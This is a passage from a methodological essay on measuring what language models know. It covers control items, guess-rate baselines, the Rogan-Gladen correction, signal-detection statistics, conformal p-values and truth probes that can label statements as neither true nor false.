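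A constant answer uses nothing from the model, so the model can account for at most the difference between the two results, about 11 points for native languages. Even that difference is uncertain, because it rests on seven wrong answers. The author attributes the success of "French" to how common it is among the people tested. The gate may also have helped, because someone connected to France by other facts in the database probably does speak French. In that case, the gate was picking out French speakers without needing the model's proposal.

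An earlier test with invented names did not reveal the problem. The author tried 12 invented entities with six kinds of fact, and the gate accepted none of the 72 proposals. But the database has no entries for invented entities, so the gate had no evidence to confirm any proposal and would have rejected all 72 whatever the model contained. The step that reads the activations had produced a confident proposal for every invented name.

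The method did better once the author excluded the most common answers. In a run over 62,000 names, the gate accepted 696 answers. It accepted 32 when the author paired the proposals with the wrong names, and one when a random direction replaced the fitted transformation. The author sampled 400 of the accepted answers. Outside sources covered 107 of them, and 90.7% of those 107 were right. This is much better evidence that the activations carry some of the facts.

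A baseline also needs as many attempts as the method gets. The same author searched about 396,000 directions in the model's weights for ones that promote particular programming idioms, and found a match for all 13. A baseline of 500 random directions matched none. But when the author tried as many random directions as real ones, the real ones did between 0.7 and 1.8 times as well as the random ones.

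### Answers guessed from the name

A method can vary its answers and still ignore the names. To test for this, researchers can keep the method's answers but shuffle which name each one belongs to. If q(a) is the share of the method's answers that are *a*, and r(a) is the share of people for whom *a* is true, the average score after shuffling is

Σ q(a) × r(a)

Suppose that 60 of 100 people are American, 30 French and 10 Japanese, and that a method answers "American" 70 times, "French" 20 times and "Japanese" 10 times. The shuffled score averages 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 49%, while always answering "American" scores 60%. If the method scores 55%, its answers may have some connection to the names, but always answering "American" would still be more accurate. The average shuffled score can't be higher than the score of the best constant answer, because it's a weighted average of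 the constant answers' scores, r(a).

Shuffling the answers doesn't catch guesses based on the name. A verbalizer that places Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan will beat the shuffled pairing even if it has read nothing about him. PersonaQA's shuffled names solve this by changing the facts before the model learns them, so that the name suggests the wrong country. Researchers who work with real facts can't change them, but they can show the names alone to a model that lacks the facts and count how often it guesses right.

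### When "known" and "old" are the same label

The wording of a question can also reveal how likely the model is to know the answer. Researchers often train probes to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. If they mix easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training cutoff, the model will get most of the old questions right and most of the new ones wrong. A probe that only recognises recent years will then seem to detect what the model knows.

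Kazei built a question set, ConfabQA, to separate the two. Of its 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema, 143 are about well-known older facts, 153 about obscure older facts, and 488 about events after the cutoff. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, got 80.7% of the older questions right but only 0.2% of the later ones. Predicting that the model gets every older question right and every later one wrong would be correct for 92.6% of the questions. A probe trained on the model's activations reached 94.3%.

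The obscure questions cover facts that were probably in the training data but that a small model is likely to miss, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor in 1968. Qwen3-1.7B, the small model that Kazei studied most closely, got 62.2% of the well-known questions right, 33.3% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of the later ones. It got 47.3% of the older questions right overall, so knowing that a question is old is no longer enough to tell whether the model knows the answer. A probe trained and tested only on the older questions can't use the cutoff, because all of those questions fall before it.

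Kazei compared the probes with four classifiers that did not use the activations. The first used the words of the question. The second used features such as the question's length, its capital letters and any year it contained. The third added the subject area, and the fourth also added whether Kazei had classed the question as well known, obscure or later. The table shows the accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B, and the last column gives the probe's lead over the best of these classifiers in percentage points.

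| What the probe predicts | Questions | Always choosing the commoner label | Best classifier without activations | Probe | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or not, all questions | 784 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Right or not, older questions | 296 | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Right or not, obscure questions | 153 | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Before or after the cutoff | 784 | 62.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% | +3.0 |
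| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, later questions | 393 | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

On the older questions, the probe is 32 points better than always choosing the more common label, but only 3 points better than a classifier that uses the question. For correctness, the probe's accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points between the parts of the data that Kazei held out in turn, so none of those three leads is reliable. The probe also had an advantage because its score comes from the best of 29 layers. When Kazei scrambled the labels, choosing the best layer was enough to give the probe an average lead of 0.6 points.

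The question predicts the model's success so well partly because the model is better at some subjects than others. Qwen3-1.7B got 77.1% of the older history questions right, but only 26.8% of the older cinema questions. Predicting "right" for history and culture and "wrong" for science and cinema would be correct for 70.9% of the older questions.

Kazei's results on other data, however, suggest that probes don't rely only on the question. On PopQA and TriviaQA, two existing sets of factual questions, Llama's probe beat the best question-only classifier by 24.9 and 21.3 points, while Qwen3-1.7B's probe led by 4.4 and 9.6 points. Model size doesn't explain the difference between Llama and Qwen, since the larger Qwen3-4B led by only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects that it comes from a stage of Llama's training in which Meta taught the model to refuse questions it tended to get wrong, but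 didn't test this.

The probe did best at predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would refuse or give a wrong answer. All 147 refusals were on questions about later events. On 30 of these questions, Kazei pushed the model's activations away from refusal just before it began to answer. With a strong push, 77% of the answers were wrong and about 7% were right. The model seems to have known few of the answers it refused to give, which is reassuring for using such questions as controls, though the test covered only one small model and 30 questions.

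### An audit of the later questions

The 488 later questions would still make poor control items as they stand. Kazei ran an automated web search on 400 of them whose answers nobody had checked. It flagged 22 with a wrong answer or a false premise, 43 ambiguous ones and 63 groups of near-duplicates. According to the dates recorded with the questions, 107 of the later ones concern facts that predate the set's cutoff of September 2024, 74 of them by more than a month. For example, one asks which Taylor Swift album came out on 19 April 2024. These counts are approximate because nobody has verified the search's findings and some of the recorded dates are wrong.

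The model had probably also seen some of the facts. Qwen3-1.7B did better on the later science questions (42.0%) than on the older ones (28.7%). Kazei traces the difference to a handful of questions about OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, whose answers the model seems to have learned in post-training. Science accounts for 50 of its 95 correct answers on later questions.

Qwen also graded its own answers. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded all 784 with web search, it marked 45 wrong that Qwen had marked correct. The 19.5% on later questions therefore reflects contamination, misdated questions and generous grading as well as guesses, so it is not a guess rate.

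### Predicting the event

Even when the dates are right, a model may be able to predict what happened. Forecasting studies usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models with people on Metaculus, a forecasting website, using only the predictions people made in a question's first two weeks. On questions from after the models' cutoffs, the models' average score was 0.24 and the people's was 0.243, where lower is better. On questions from before the cutoffs, which the models were told to answer while ignoring what they knew, the models scored 0.11 and the people 0.232. The people found the two sets about equally hard, so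 the models' advantage on the earlier questions must have come from facts they had seen. Each model's score also jumped at its own cutoff, in September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2. If later events had been harder to predict, both models would have got worse at the same time.

A Brier score of 0.24 is only slightly better than answering 50% every time, but we can't work out from it how often the model is right. If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate and the likelier outcome always has probability p, the expected score is p(1 − p), and 0.24 corresponds to being right 60% of the time. A forecaster who is always certain and right 76% of the time also scores 0.24. For a control set of yes/no questions, researchers therefore have to count the right answers.

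*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that overconfidence is common. On 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, leading models were overconfident and mostly did worse than the base rate, a forecast based only on how often such events happen. Expert forecasters also beat leading models on the ForecastBench benchmark. In a 2023 study, single models without a search tool did little better than chance. However, the combined forecasts of 12 models rivalled those of a human crowd on 31 yes/no questions. These results all date from 2025 or earlier, and a newer model may well predict more events, so its guess rate needs a new measurement.

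Open questions are much safer than yes/no questions, because always answering "no" can score well above half if most of the events asked about never happen. A question about the exact result of a match has no such default answer.

### Answers that used to be true

A model can also give an answer that was true when its training data ended. For example, it might say that George Foreman, who died on 21 March 2025, is still alive. Pęzik and colleagues give this as a hypothetical example of what could go wrong in grading.

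A similar case did occur in ConfabQA, where the grader scored two denials of a film's existence differently. Asked about Ridley Scott's 2024 sequel to *Gladiator*, Qwen3-1.7B replied that Scott had made no such film, and the grader marked the answer wrong. Asked who starred in the 2025 film *Mickey 17*, the model replied that no such film existed as of its 2023 cutoff, and the grader marked this as a refusal.

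It's better to give outdated answers their own label, which requires question writers to record the answer from before the event next to the new one. Otherwise, an outdated answer looks like contamination if the grader accepts it, and counts as a made-up fact if the grader marks it wrong, although it was correct when the training data ended. An outdated answer is also evidence that the control works, because a model that names the previous holder of an office probably hasn't learned about the successor.

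### Contamination, inference or luck

A right answer on a control item is a sign of contamination if the fact reached the model, of inference if the model worked it out from other information, and of luck otherwise. These checks help to tell them apart:

1. Check the answer by hand, and find out when it first became public. If that was before the cutoff, or if anybody could have calculated the answer, remove the question.
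2. Ask again with search tools off and nothing in the prompt except the question. If the right answer disappears, it probably came from the prompt or a tool, which counts as contamination.
3. Ask several times in different words. A lucky answer will often change. If the answer stays the same, ask the question about other names, because the model may give that answer to everybody.
4. Ask an older model, or a copy that was never taught the fact. If it is right about as often, the answers come from inference or luck.
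5. Ask for a detail that nobody could work out. One of the questions that Pęzik and colleagues give as an example asks for Eileen Gu's total score in the Big Air event at the 2022 Winter Olympics, which was 188.25. A model could guess that she won, but if it gives the exact score, it has almost certainly seen a report.
6. Compare the number of right answers with the number that guessing would produce. With a guess rate of 5%, 100 questions should yield about five right answers, and ten or more would come up by chance only about 3% of the time.
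7. Sort the right answers by the date of the event. If most of them fall in the first few months after the stated cutoff, the training data probably ran later than the developer said. Lucky guesses should be spread evenly over the whole period.

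## Scoring the controls and correcting an estimate of what the model knows

Once researchers have removed faulty items and measured the guess rate, they can use a method's reports to estimate how much the model knows. The example used from here on has made-up numbers. A researcher runs an elicitation method on 100 positive controls, 100 control items and 200 target items. The method reports that the model knows the answer for 90 of the positive controls, 18 of the control items and 124 (62%) of the target items.

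### What to record for each control item

On each control item, the method answers confidently, hedges ("possibly Veloria") or abstains. Suppose that 100 control items produce 18 confident answers, 10 hedged answers and 72 abstentions. The false-knowledge rate is the number of confident answers divided by the number of control items, or 18%. Dividing by only the 28 answered items would give 64%, because it would leave out the 72 correct abstentions.

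Some confident answers will be correct by luck. If 3 of the 18 are, the researcher should record them to help estimate the guess rate. The false-knowledge rate stays at 18%, because the model couldn't have known those three answers either.

Researchers need a rule for scoring hedged answers. Counting them as reports of knowledge would raise the rate to 28%. Counting them or not is defensible if the researcher chooses before seeing the results and applies the same rule to the positive controls and target items. For a probe, the counterpart of a hedge may be a set of labels. The wrapper that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad put around their probes can return several labels or none, and neither result is a report of knowledge. Several labels mean that the wrapper can't distinguish between them, and none means that the statement is too unusual for any of them.

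### Why a test needs positive controls

Positive controls expose a method that passes the control items only because it never reports knowledge. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar failure in a language model that checked the conversations of automated transaction agents for defects. In one batch the model flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The standard correction for a detector's errors, described below, gave an estimate of zero or less, because it is calculated from the detector's reports and there were none.

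Positive controls should include difficult items, since a method may detect what a model knows about Paris but miss what it knows about less famous places. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) matched 50 questions about fake entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, with 50 about real ones. It also included 20 questions about obscure real things, such as the capital of Nauru, and 10 about real names that sound invented, such as Vanuatu. A method that reports ignorance about Vanuatu may be reacting to the sound of the name. But an obscure fact is a positive control only if the researcher has separate evidence that the model knows it, such as having taught the model that fact.

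### The corrected share

Let *k* be the share of target facts that the model knows. The method reports knowledge on 90% of those facts and, by mistake, on 18% of the rest, so the share of targets with a report should be

0.62 = 0.90 × *k* + 0.18 × (1 − *k*)

Solving for *k* gives

*k* = (0.62 − 0.18) / (0.90 − 0.18) = 0.61

In general, *k* = (T − F) / (P − F), where T, F and P are the report rates on target items, control items and positive controls. The formula comes from disease testing. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave the adjustment. Epidemiologists call P the sensitivity of the test and 1 − F its specificity.

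In the example, the model knows about 122 of the 200 target facts. The method reports 110 of these and 14 of the 78 that the model doesn't know, so about 11% of its 124 reports are false.

The corrected share of 61% is close to the raw 62% only because the 14 false reports nearly cancel the 12 known facts that the method missed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language models that grade answers and derives the point where the two errors balance. In the notation used here, the raw share is too high when the true share is below F / (F + 1 − P), which is 0.64 in the example, and too low when it is above. The further the true share is from this point, the larger the correction. If the method had reported knowledge on 30% of the targets, the corrected share would be 17%, and half of the reports would be false. The false-knowledge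 rate would still be 18%, so a reader can't use it alone to judge what share of a method's reports are correct.

### When the controls and the targets are not alike

The formula assumes that the error rate on the control items also holds for the target facts the model doesn't know, and that the error rate on the positive controls holds for those it does know. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the estimate stays sound even if the proportion of known to unknown facts differs between the controls and the targets, as long as the method's reports depend only on whether the model knows the fact.

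That is a strong condition, and a method that reacts to odd names breaks it. If its true error rate on unknown targets is 35% instead of 18%, the corrected share is

(0.62 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35) = 0.49

The model would then know 98 of the target facts instead of 122, and 29% of the method's reports would be false. Positive controls that are too easy cause the opposite error. If the method detects 90% of famous facts but only 75% of the target facts the model knows, the formula underestimates the model's knowledge. The table gives the corrected share under both kinds of error.

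| True error rate on unknown targets | Method detects 90% of known targets | Method detects 75% of known targets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 18% | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 35% | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.48 |

I would trust a range from such a table more than the single figure of 0.61 unless the researcher randomly assigned facts to the taught and withheld sets and drew the targets from the same pool.

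Counting the hedged answers as reports partly checks whether the controls and targets are alike. If they are, any consistent scoring rule should give about the same corrected share, so a large difference means that they are not. Suppose that counting hedged answers as reports gives 96% for the positive controls, 28% for the control items and 70% for the targets. The corrected share is then 0.62, close to the 0.61 from the stricter count.

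An estimate below 0 or above 1 is another warning. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026) that this happens when the error rates could not have produced the observed share. Chance alone can push an estimate slightly below 0. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to correct a language model's judgements about whether two reviews make the same point, sets negative estimates to 0. It's better to publish the negative value too, because one far below 0 shows that the controls don't fit the targets.

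Error rates measured on one model may also be wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by having language models grade two other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one grader's P − F was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. Using one model's error rates for both can make the weaker model look clearly better, as happened in Fiedler's data. In the constructed example, suppose a second model has a false-knowledge rate of 30% and the method reports knowledge on 64% of its targets. Its corrected share is 0.57, so it knows less than the first model. With the first model's false-knowledge rate of 18%, its corrected share would be 0.64, and it would appear to know more.

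### Separating accuracy from bias

A method can lower its false-knowledge rate just by reporting knowledge less often. Psychologists met the same problem with overclaiming. In the questionnaire that Paulhus and colleagues used, 30 of the 150 items were foils. They decided against measuring overclaiming by the share of foils that a person claimed to know, because this share often rises with the share of real items claimed. They used signal-detection theory instead, which gives separate measures of accuracy and bias:

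d′ = z(P) − z(F)

*c* = −½ × (z(P) + z(F))

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. The theory assumes that the evidence for known and unknown facts forms two bell curves of equal width. d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations, and *c* is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. A positive *c* means that the method is biased towards reporting facts as unknown.

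In the constructed example, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.18) is −0.92, so d′ is 2.20 and *c* is −0.18. A stricter method that reports knowledge on 70% of the positive controls and 5% of the control items has a d′ of 2.17 and a *c* of 0.56. The two methods separate known from unknown facts about equally well, but the first has a false-knowledge rate more than three times as high.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found a real pair of this kind on a benchmark that tests whether models know when to call a tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples. The researchers also point out that *c* depends on the benchmark's mix of examples. A value of *c* from invented cities therefore can't be compared with one from later events.

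Bias can also be a preference for a particular answer word. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models the same questions in reversed form, so that "No" meant "act". For four of the models, most of the apparent caution was a preference for answering "No". Researchers can run the same check on a verbalizer by asking both whether the model knows a fact and whether it is ignorant of that fact.

If a method makes no errors on the control items, z(F) is infinite. A common remedy is to replace a rate of 0 or 1 with (count + 0.5) / (number of items + 1). *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses this correction. The correction makes d′ depend on the size of the control set. A method that scores 90% on the positive controls and makes no errors on the control items has a d′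 of about 3.7 with 60 control items and 4.4 with 600.

### Thresholds and p-values

Many methods give a score instead of a verdict. For a probe, it may be the distance from the threshold. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses the average log probability per token of the model's answer. With scores, researchers can use the control items to set the threshold and to compute a p-value for each target:

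p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (number of controls + 1)

If 3 of the 100 controls score at least as high as a target, the target's p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. This is the chance that the target would rank in the top four if the model didn't know the fact and the target were no different from the controls, because its score would then be equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks.

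The 1 in the numerator counts the target itself. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that without it, testing 30,000 genes against 1,000 random shuffles each would give about 30 genes a p-value of exactly zero, even if no gene had any effect. No later correction can remove them, because a p-value of zero is still zero after correction.

With 100 controls, the researcher can keep the false-knowledge rate at about 5% by counting a score as knowledge only if it is higher than the fifth-highest control score. An unknown target then passes with probability 5/101. This is an average over all the control sets the researcher might have drawn. With any one set, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn that a researcher with an "unlucky" set will be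 wrong systematically, because every later test uses the same controls. They offer adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of researchers, such as 90%, but using them means missing more real cases.

The researcher needs fresh controls to measure the false-knowledge rate at the chosen threshold, because the threshold was set so that exactly 4 of the original 100 score above it. Controls used to train a probe are also unsuitable, since the probe's scores on them will be misleadingly low. When data are scarce, some researchers skip the second measurement. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* chooses the cutoff for an antibody test to reach a given specificity, then uses that intended specificity in the Rogan-Gladen formula. This saves data, but the corrected share will be wrong if the cutoff's actual specificity differs from the intended one.

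A low p-value means that the target's score would be unusual for a control item. If the targets are famous names and the controls are strange ones, every target may get a low p-value regardless of what the model knows.

### Testing many facts

With 200 targets, a 5% threshold would accept about ten facts even if the model knew none of them. The usual correction is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted facts. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *j* for which the *j*-th p-value is at most *j* × 0.05 / 200. The *j* facts with the smallest p-values count as known.

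This procedure needs many controls to accept only a few facts. With 100 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so the procedure accepts either at least 40 of the 200 facts or none. Accepting just one would require a p-value of 0.00025, and therefore 3,999 controls.

The 124 reports in the constructed example would not pass the procedure. If they come from a threshold that 18 of the 100 controls exceed, the weakest report has a p-value of up to 19/101, or 0.19, and the procedure's limit would be 0.03. The procedure is strict partly because it allows for the possibility that the model knows none of the 200 facts. Based on the corrected share, about 39% of them are unknown, so the estimate of false reports is 11%, much lower than the 30% that the procedure would assign to the same list. Storey's correction, a variant of the procedure, estimates the unknown share from the p-values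 themselves.

Because all the targets share one set of controls, their p-values are slightly correlated. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average. But Fisher's test, which combines all the p-values to check whether the model knows any of the facts, gives too many false alarms. With three times as many targets as controls, its false alarm rate is about 20% when it should be 5%.

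### How many controls are enough

A method that makes no errors on 60 control items may still have a false-knowledge rate of about 5%. If the true rate is *r*, the probability of no errors in 60 independent items is (1 − *r*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is 4.9%. When there are no errors, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of items. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, a researcher needs 299 controls without an error.

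For the corrected share, the uncertainty comes from all three sets of items. Its approximate variance is

[T(1 − T)/n_T + (1 − *k*)² × F(1 − F)/n_F + *k*² × P(1 − P)/n_P] / (P − F)²

where n_T, n_F and n_P are the numbers of target items, control items and positive controls. In the constructed example, the standard error is 0.058, so the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.72. The divisor makes a weak method very costly. If P − F were 0.36 instead of 0.72, the same uncertainty in the numerator would make the interval twice as wide.

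In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Edwards and colleagues corrected this figure using a validation study in which the rapid test was positive for 208 of 221 infected people and 1 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected share was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance came from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. If the one false positive had been negative, the corrected share would have been 5.7%.

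Lee, Zeng and colleagues estimate that about 200 human-graded answers keep the interval shorter than 0.1 in one of their examples. That example is favourable because the corrected share is zero and they cut off the part of the interval below zero. In the constructed example, an interval that short would require about 166 control items and 166 positive controls, even with unlimited targets.

The best ratio of control items to positive controls depends on how much the model knows. In the constructed example, the best design has slightly more positive controls than control items. If the model knew only 10% of the target facts, the best design would have about eleven times as many control items as positive controls, because most errors would be false reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with ten items of each kind and using the results to choose the rest.

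### Repeated questions about one name

These calculations assume independent items. A researcher who asks about 20 invented people in three wordings each gets 60 answers about only 20 people. A method that treats an invented name as real in one wording will probably do so in the other two. If the wordings always agree, no errors in 60 answers is the same evidence as no errors in 20, and the true error rate could be as high as 14%.

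When answers about the same name are partly correlated, a common rule of thumb estimates the equivalent number of independent answers by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per name and ρ is the correlation. With 20 names, five questions each and a correlation of 0.6, the 100 answers are worth about 29 independent ones.

Resampling whole names avoids having to estimate the correlation. Lee and colleagues, who compared ratings of real products and invented twins, treated the item as the unit of information even though they had about 360 ratings per item on average. They resampled the items with replacement 10,000 times, kept each real item with its twin, and took the interval from the spread of the results. For the corrected share, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did the same with 82 scientific papers and also redrew the error rates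 each time. A test of elicitation methods can resample the names in all three sets and recompute T, F and P together.

### What contaminated controls do

Contaminated controls make a method look less accurate than it is and make a model seem to know less than it does. Suppose that 10 of the 100 control facts had reached the model in training, and the method correctly reports 9 of them. If its true error rate is 10%, it also reports 9 of the other 90, for a total of 18. The 18% in the constructed example could therefore come from a method with a 10% error rate. The corrected share should then be (0.62 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.65 instead of 0.61. In general, if a share *q* of the controls is contaminated and the model knows a share *k* of the targets, the formula gives (*k* − *q*) / (1 − *q*) instead of *k*.

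Positive controls that the model doesn't know have the opposite effect. If a tenth of them are unknown, the true share in the example is 0.55.

Contamination distorts p-values more, because leaked facts score as high as other known facts. With ten leaked facts among 100 controls, more than half of the facts the model knows would fail a test at the 5% level. The researcher should drop a control only when its publication date or a match in the training text indicates a leak. Dropping controls because the method scores them as known would artificially lower its false-knowledge rate, as happened with the invented twins.

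## What the controls show about probes that read activations

A truth probe learns from statements that people have already labelled true or false, such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia". The researcher usually saves the activations of the last token at one layer. The simplest probe takes the average activation of the true statements, μ₁, subtracts that of the false ones, μ₀, and uses the difference as a direction. A new statement with activation h gets the score

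s = (μ₁ − μ₀) Σ⁻¹ h + b

where Σ describes how the activations vary within each group and b puts zero halfway between the two groups' average scores. The probe calls the statement true if s is positive and false if it is negative.

A probe gives every activation a score, so even the Staakess sentence gets a label. The size of the score doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that a score near the threshold can mean the model is uncertain or the probe reads that layer badly. A large score shows only that the activation lies far along the probe's direction, and an odd name might put it there as easily as a stored fact.

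### How conformal prediction lets a probe decline

Conformal prediction, the wrapper that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added, keeps a label only if the score would not be unusual for it. They run the finished probe on a separate calibration set of true and false statements and record a margin for each one, which is s for a true statement and −s for a false one. A negative margin means that the probe was wrong. For a new statement with score s, the p-value of the label "true" is

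p = (1 + number of calibration margins no larger than s) / (1 + number of calibration statements)

The p-value of "false" uses −s instead of s. The probe keeps each label whose p-value is above 0.1. If exactly one label remains, the probe gives it as the answer. If both or neither remain, it declines.

This rule creates a band of scores around the threshold. If q is the margin that a tenth of the calibration statements fall below, the rule keeps "true" when s is above q and "false" when s is below −q. A probe that is right on more than 90% of the calibration statements has a positive q, so scores between −q and q lose both labels. A less accurate probe has a negative q, and scores in the band keep both. Outside the band the probe always gives one answer, even when the score is more extreme than any it produced for a real statement. The method guarantees that the correct label is kept at least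 90% of the time on average, but only for statements that resemble the calibration set, which sentences about Staakess do not.

### Sixteen models and six methods

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested seven base models and nine chat models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, all open and with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of statements: 7,252 about cities (1,752 of them invented), 6,903 about medicines (1,000 invented) and 8,500 about words (3,500 invented). They used about 55% of each set for training, 20% for calibration and 25% for testing.

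They compared six methods. In one, the model classifies the statement by answering a multiple-choice question. Three are two-way probes with the conformal wrapper: the mean-difference probe described above, a probe called TTPD that fits separate directions for truth and negation, and a probe that first compresses the activations to a few dimensions. The other two are three-way probes, trained on labelled examples of "true", "false" and "neither" statements.

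The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every label is right and about 0 when the labels are random. The table gives averages over the models. The average for the mean-difference probe on words covers 13 of them.

| Method | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Mean-difference probe with conformal prediction | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
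| sAwMIL, a three-way probe | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Scores for asking varied widely between models. On cities, the base version of Mistral scored 0.00 and the chat version of Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.82. The other two-way probes also scored only moderately. The other three-way probe is a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible gap. It did much better than the two-way probes when it read only the last token, but sAwMIL beat it in 46 of the 48 combinations of model and data set.

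### Invented statements with confident labels

The overall scores combine errors on real and invented statements, which the paper's breakdown by statement type separates. These results are for the mean-difference probe with its wrapper.

| Model | Statements | Invented: called true | Invented: called false | Invented: declined | True: declined | False: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | Cities | 7% | 66% | 27% | 9% | 7% |
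| Gemma 2 9B, chat | Cities | 79% | 19% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, chat | Cities | 38% | 59% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Bio-Medical Llama 8B | Cities | 34% | 23% | 42% | 10% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, chat | Medicines | 46% | 44% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemma 7B, base | Words | 37% | 36% | 28% | 20% | 18% |

For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the false-knowledge rate on invented cities is 98%. The probe also gives a definite label to 98% of the real statements, so getting a definite label is no evidence that the model knows the answer. In the correction formula, P − F would be zero and the corrected share would be undefined. Bio-Medical Llama has the best result in this table, but the probe still gives a definite label to 57% of the invented statements.

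The labels for statements about invented cities look arbitrary. TTPD labelled practically all of them false for the base version of Gemma 2 9B and 98% of them true for the chat version. A probe could defensibly label the affirmative statements false, because a city that doesn't exist is not in any country, but by the same reasoning it should label the negated statements true. Half of the statements are negated, so a consistent probe would label about half of them true, and neither result is close to that.

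The paper's shares for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on cities imply an MCC of about 0.55, but its list of scores gives 0.80. To reach 0.80, the probe would have to decline about three quarters of the invented statements while declining around a tenth of the real ones. The listed scores come from the best-performing layer, and the shares may come from another. If so, the severity of the failure depends on the layer, and a researcher could not tell which layers are bad without invented statements.

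### The three-way probe

sAwMIL reads the activations of every token in the sentence, because the truth of a statement doesn't always show most clearly at the end. In one of the paper's examples, the two-way probe correctly treated a statement as false at its full stop but switched to "true" at a question mark later in the text.

Training has three steps:

1. For each label, such as "true", the researchers fit a classifier on whole sentences, assuming that at least one token in a true sentence carries the signal and that no token in the others does.
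2. They use this classifier to score the tokens of the true sentences and mark the highest-scoring ones as positive, but only tokens in the part that completes the claim ("Latvia" in the Riga sentence).
3. They fit a new classifier on the individual tokens with these marks.

They do this for "true", "false" and "neither", then combine the three classifiers into one set of probabilities and add conformal prediction.

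The comparison with two-way probes favours sAwMIL in two ways. First, sAwMIL's training data includes invented statements, while the two-way probes see none before the test, so its lead in the table reflects the extra examples as well as any better design. Second, the paper also lists higher scores for sAwMIL, averaging 0.99 for cities, 0.87 for medicines and 0.89 for words, but these apparently leave out the statements on which it abstained. When a two-way probe declines to label a real statement, it is marked wrong for answering "neither". The table above counts every test statement for sAwMIL, and its lead is still large.

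A harder test is to train a probe on one subject and test it on another. A probe trained on words scored 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on medicines, while one trained on cities scored 0.62 on medicines and 0.63 on words. The transfer is impressive because city names, drug names and nouns have little in common, but the invented names all came from the same kind of letter-by-letter generator, so a probe that had learned to recognise its output would transfer too. None of the six methods uses only the spelling of the names, which would have shown how much of the transfer this explains.

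Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the directions affect what the model writes. They gave it an unfinished sentence such as "The city of Riga is in", pushed the last token's activation along the "true" direction, and compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random ending of the same length. The two effects differed in 41 of 48 combinations for sAwMIL's direction, 40 for TTPD's and 24 for the mean-difference probe's. This is evidence that models use something close to the "true" direction. The test did not include the "neither" direction, which matters most for control items, so it gives no evidence that models use that direction.

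They conclude that models encode a third signal, distinct from truth and falsehood, but they consider their invented statements only proxies for gaps that occur naturally in a model's knowledge.

### Suspended belief as a measurement

Dies and colleagues build on the three-way probe, treating its labels as a model's beliefs, disbeliefs and suspended beliefs. They ask how well a belief holds up when the model considers it alongside other statements. If a model finds both "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo should be more fragile than a belief with no plausible alternative.

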